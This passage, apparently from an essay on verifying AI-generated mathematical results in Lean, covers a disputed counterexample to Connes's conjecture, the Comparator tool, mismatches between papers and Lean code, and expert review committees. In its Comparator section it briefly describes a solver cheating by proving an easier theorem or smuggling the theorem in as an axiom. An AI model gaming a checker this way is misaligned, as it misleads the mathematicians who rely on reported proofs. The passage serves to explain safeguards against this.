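Errors can also spread when other people build on a library. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, calls the buildup of unchecked meanings "semantic debt". The code still compiles, but its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on.

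### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the August results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is roughly that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that the groups in the counterexample lacked a required property, the *infinite conjugacy class condition*. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique looked machine-written, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website.

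Some people asked language models which side was right. By 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public account of a qualified specialist reading the 223-line statement and explaining what it meant.

Their own description suggests the certificate settled the main point of the dispute, though they present this as a case where it couldn't. They say the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has checked that the groups satisfy the condition, and the critique is wrong about that. The remaining question is whether the other definitions are faithful. The definition of a property called (T), for example, considers only spaces from one of Lean's size levels, and an expert has to decide whether this matters.

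Kallel and El Louadi contrast the dispute with OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May. On the day of that announcement, five mathematicians published a version of the proof that they had checked and explained. This shows how useful a readable version is, but it is weaker evidence about speed, because the five had presumably seen the argument beforehand.

### Comparing a submission with a trusted statement

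A solver might misread a problem, or cheat, and prove an easier theorem with the same name. A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone first writes a trusted statement of the theorem without a proof. As Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, describe it, Comparator then does four things:

1. It builds the submission in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage if the code is malicious.
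2. It confirms that the submitted theorem matches the trusted statement.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Otherwise, a solver could add the theorem itself as an axiom.
4. It has the kernel check the proof.

Their system solved 251 of the 304 research-level problems in Lean-Eval, compared with 112 for GPT-5.6 alone. Comparator judged the solutions, so nobody had to read a proof to measure the difference.

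Comparator doesn't check whether the trusted statement is faithful, so it is most useful when someone other than the solver wrote that statement. OpenAI supplied both the statements and the proofs in August, so an outsider who ran Comparator would learn only that the proofs matched the statements.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could close this gap. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. Their argument rules out a proof, checkable by the kernel, that the statement matches the question, but it doesn't rule out an AI judge that notices differences between them as well as a person does.

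Researchers already use AI to check formal versions of published theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes an audit prompt that directs a model to look for subtle errors in them. Planting such errors would be one way to measure how many the model misses.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Buzzard says that in around 38 of the 290 October results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that these papers' main theorems were checked, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed they were.

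A different problem arises when the statement is right but the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report this mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct, so someone who learns the method from the written proof might learn a mistake. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, takes a similar view in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026). He considers mistakes in stating problems serious and differences between arguments less concerning.

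Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. But this is a worst-case result, and a judge can send back an ambiguous statement instead of resolving it, just as a judge can send back a program that doesn't obviously halt.

Cole reports that a team at ETH Zurich has built HumanLean, a system for producing formal proofs that people can read. Human reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers it formalised. That is promising, but a system that introduced mismatches in a quarter of papers would still have a 7.5% chance of introducing none in nine.

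### Three ways to organise expert review

People still have to judge fidelity and significance, so expert time is the scarce resource. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that each August result cost under $2,000 to generate, not counting failed attempts. At $2,000 each, $1 million buys 500 results. If a field has ten suitable experts who can each spare 12 days a year, and each check takes three days, they can check 40 results a year.

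A standing committee is one way to use that time. In October, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones. Lausson reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) that checking the 1,147 written pages would have to wait.

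The committee found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The kernel could not have found either problem, so this case is the clearest evidence of what expert review adds. But the review caused delay, and after complaints that the committee was withholding the proof, it released its remaining OpenAI material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

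Lattice cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the underlying problems, with proofs checked in Lean. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. Neither judgment follows from the checked proofs alone, because the first is about specific systems and the second is a forecast.

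STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has put more of the burden on authors. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

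A video can show whether an author understands a proof, but not whether the proof is right, and the author could be reading an explanation that AI wrote. Publishing names may do more to deter careless submissions. The rules have not kept numbers down. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

| Review | What it examines | Who does it | Time taken | Outcome |
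|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills | Fidelity of the theorem, and credit | Five experts | About a month from the announcement | Accepted after stronger tests; credit inadequate |
| Lattice cryptography | Consequences for systems in use | A panel of cryptographers | Initial assessment dated the same month as the papers | Current standards not broken |
| STOC 2027 | Whether authors can explain their work, alongside ordinary review | Authors and reviewers | No results yet | Submissions roughly doubled |

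These methods serve different purposes. A committee suits a famous theorem with an uncertain formal statement, and a panel suits a result that might require urgent action. Neither could handle hundreds of papers a month, which is the problem STOC's rules address.

### Errors that nobody noticed

These cases attracted attention because the problems were famous, the consequences were urgent, or people were already arguing about them, so they are not a random sample. A faulty definition in an obscure paper may have had no expert reader, and the three retractions involve only errors that someone found. The cases therefore show how review can fail or succeed, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does either.

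Two independent audits of the same random sample would help estimate how many unfaithful statements it contains. Suppose one auditor finds 20, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 20, which suggests that the second auditor's 15 are about half of the total. The total would then be about 30, including about five that both auditors missed. If the auditors tend to miss the same statements, the true number is probably higher.
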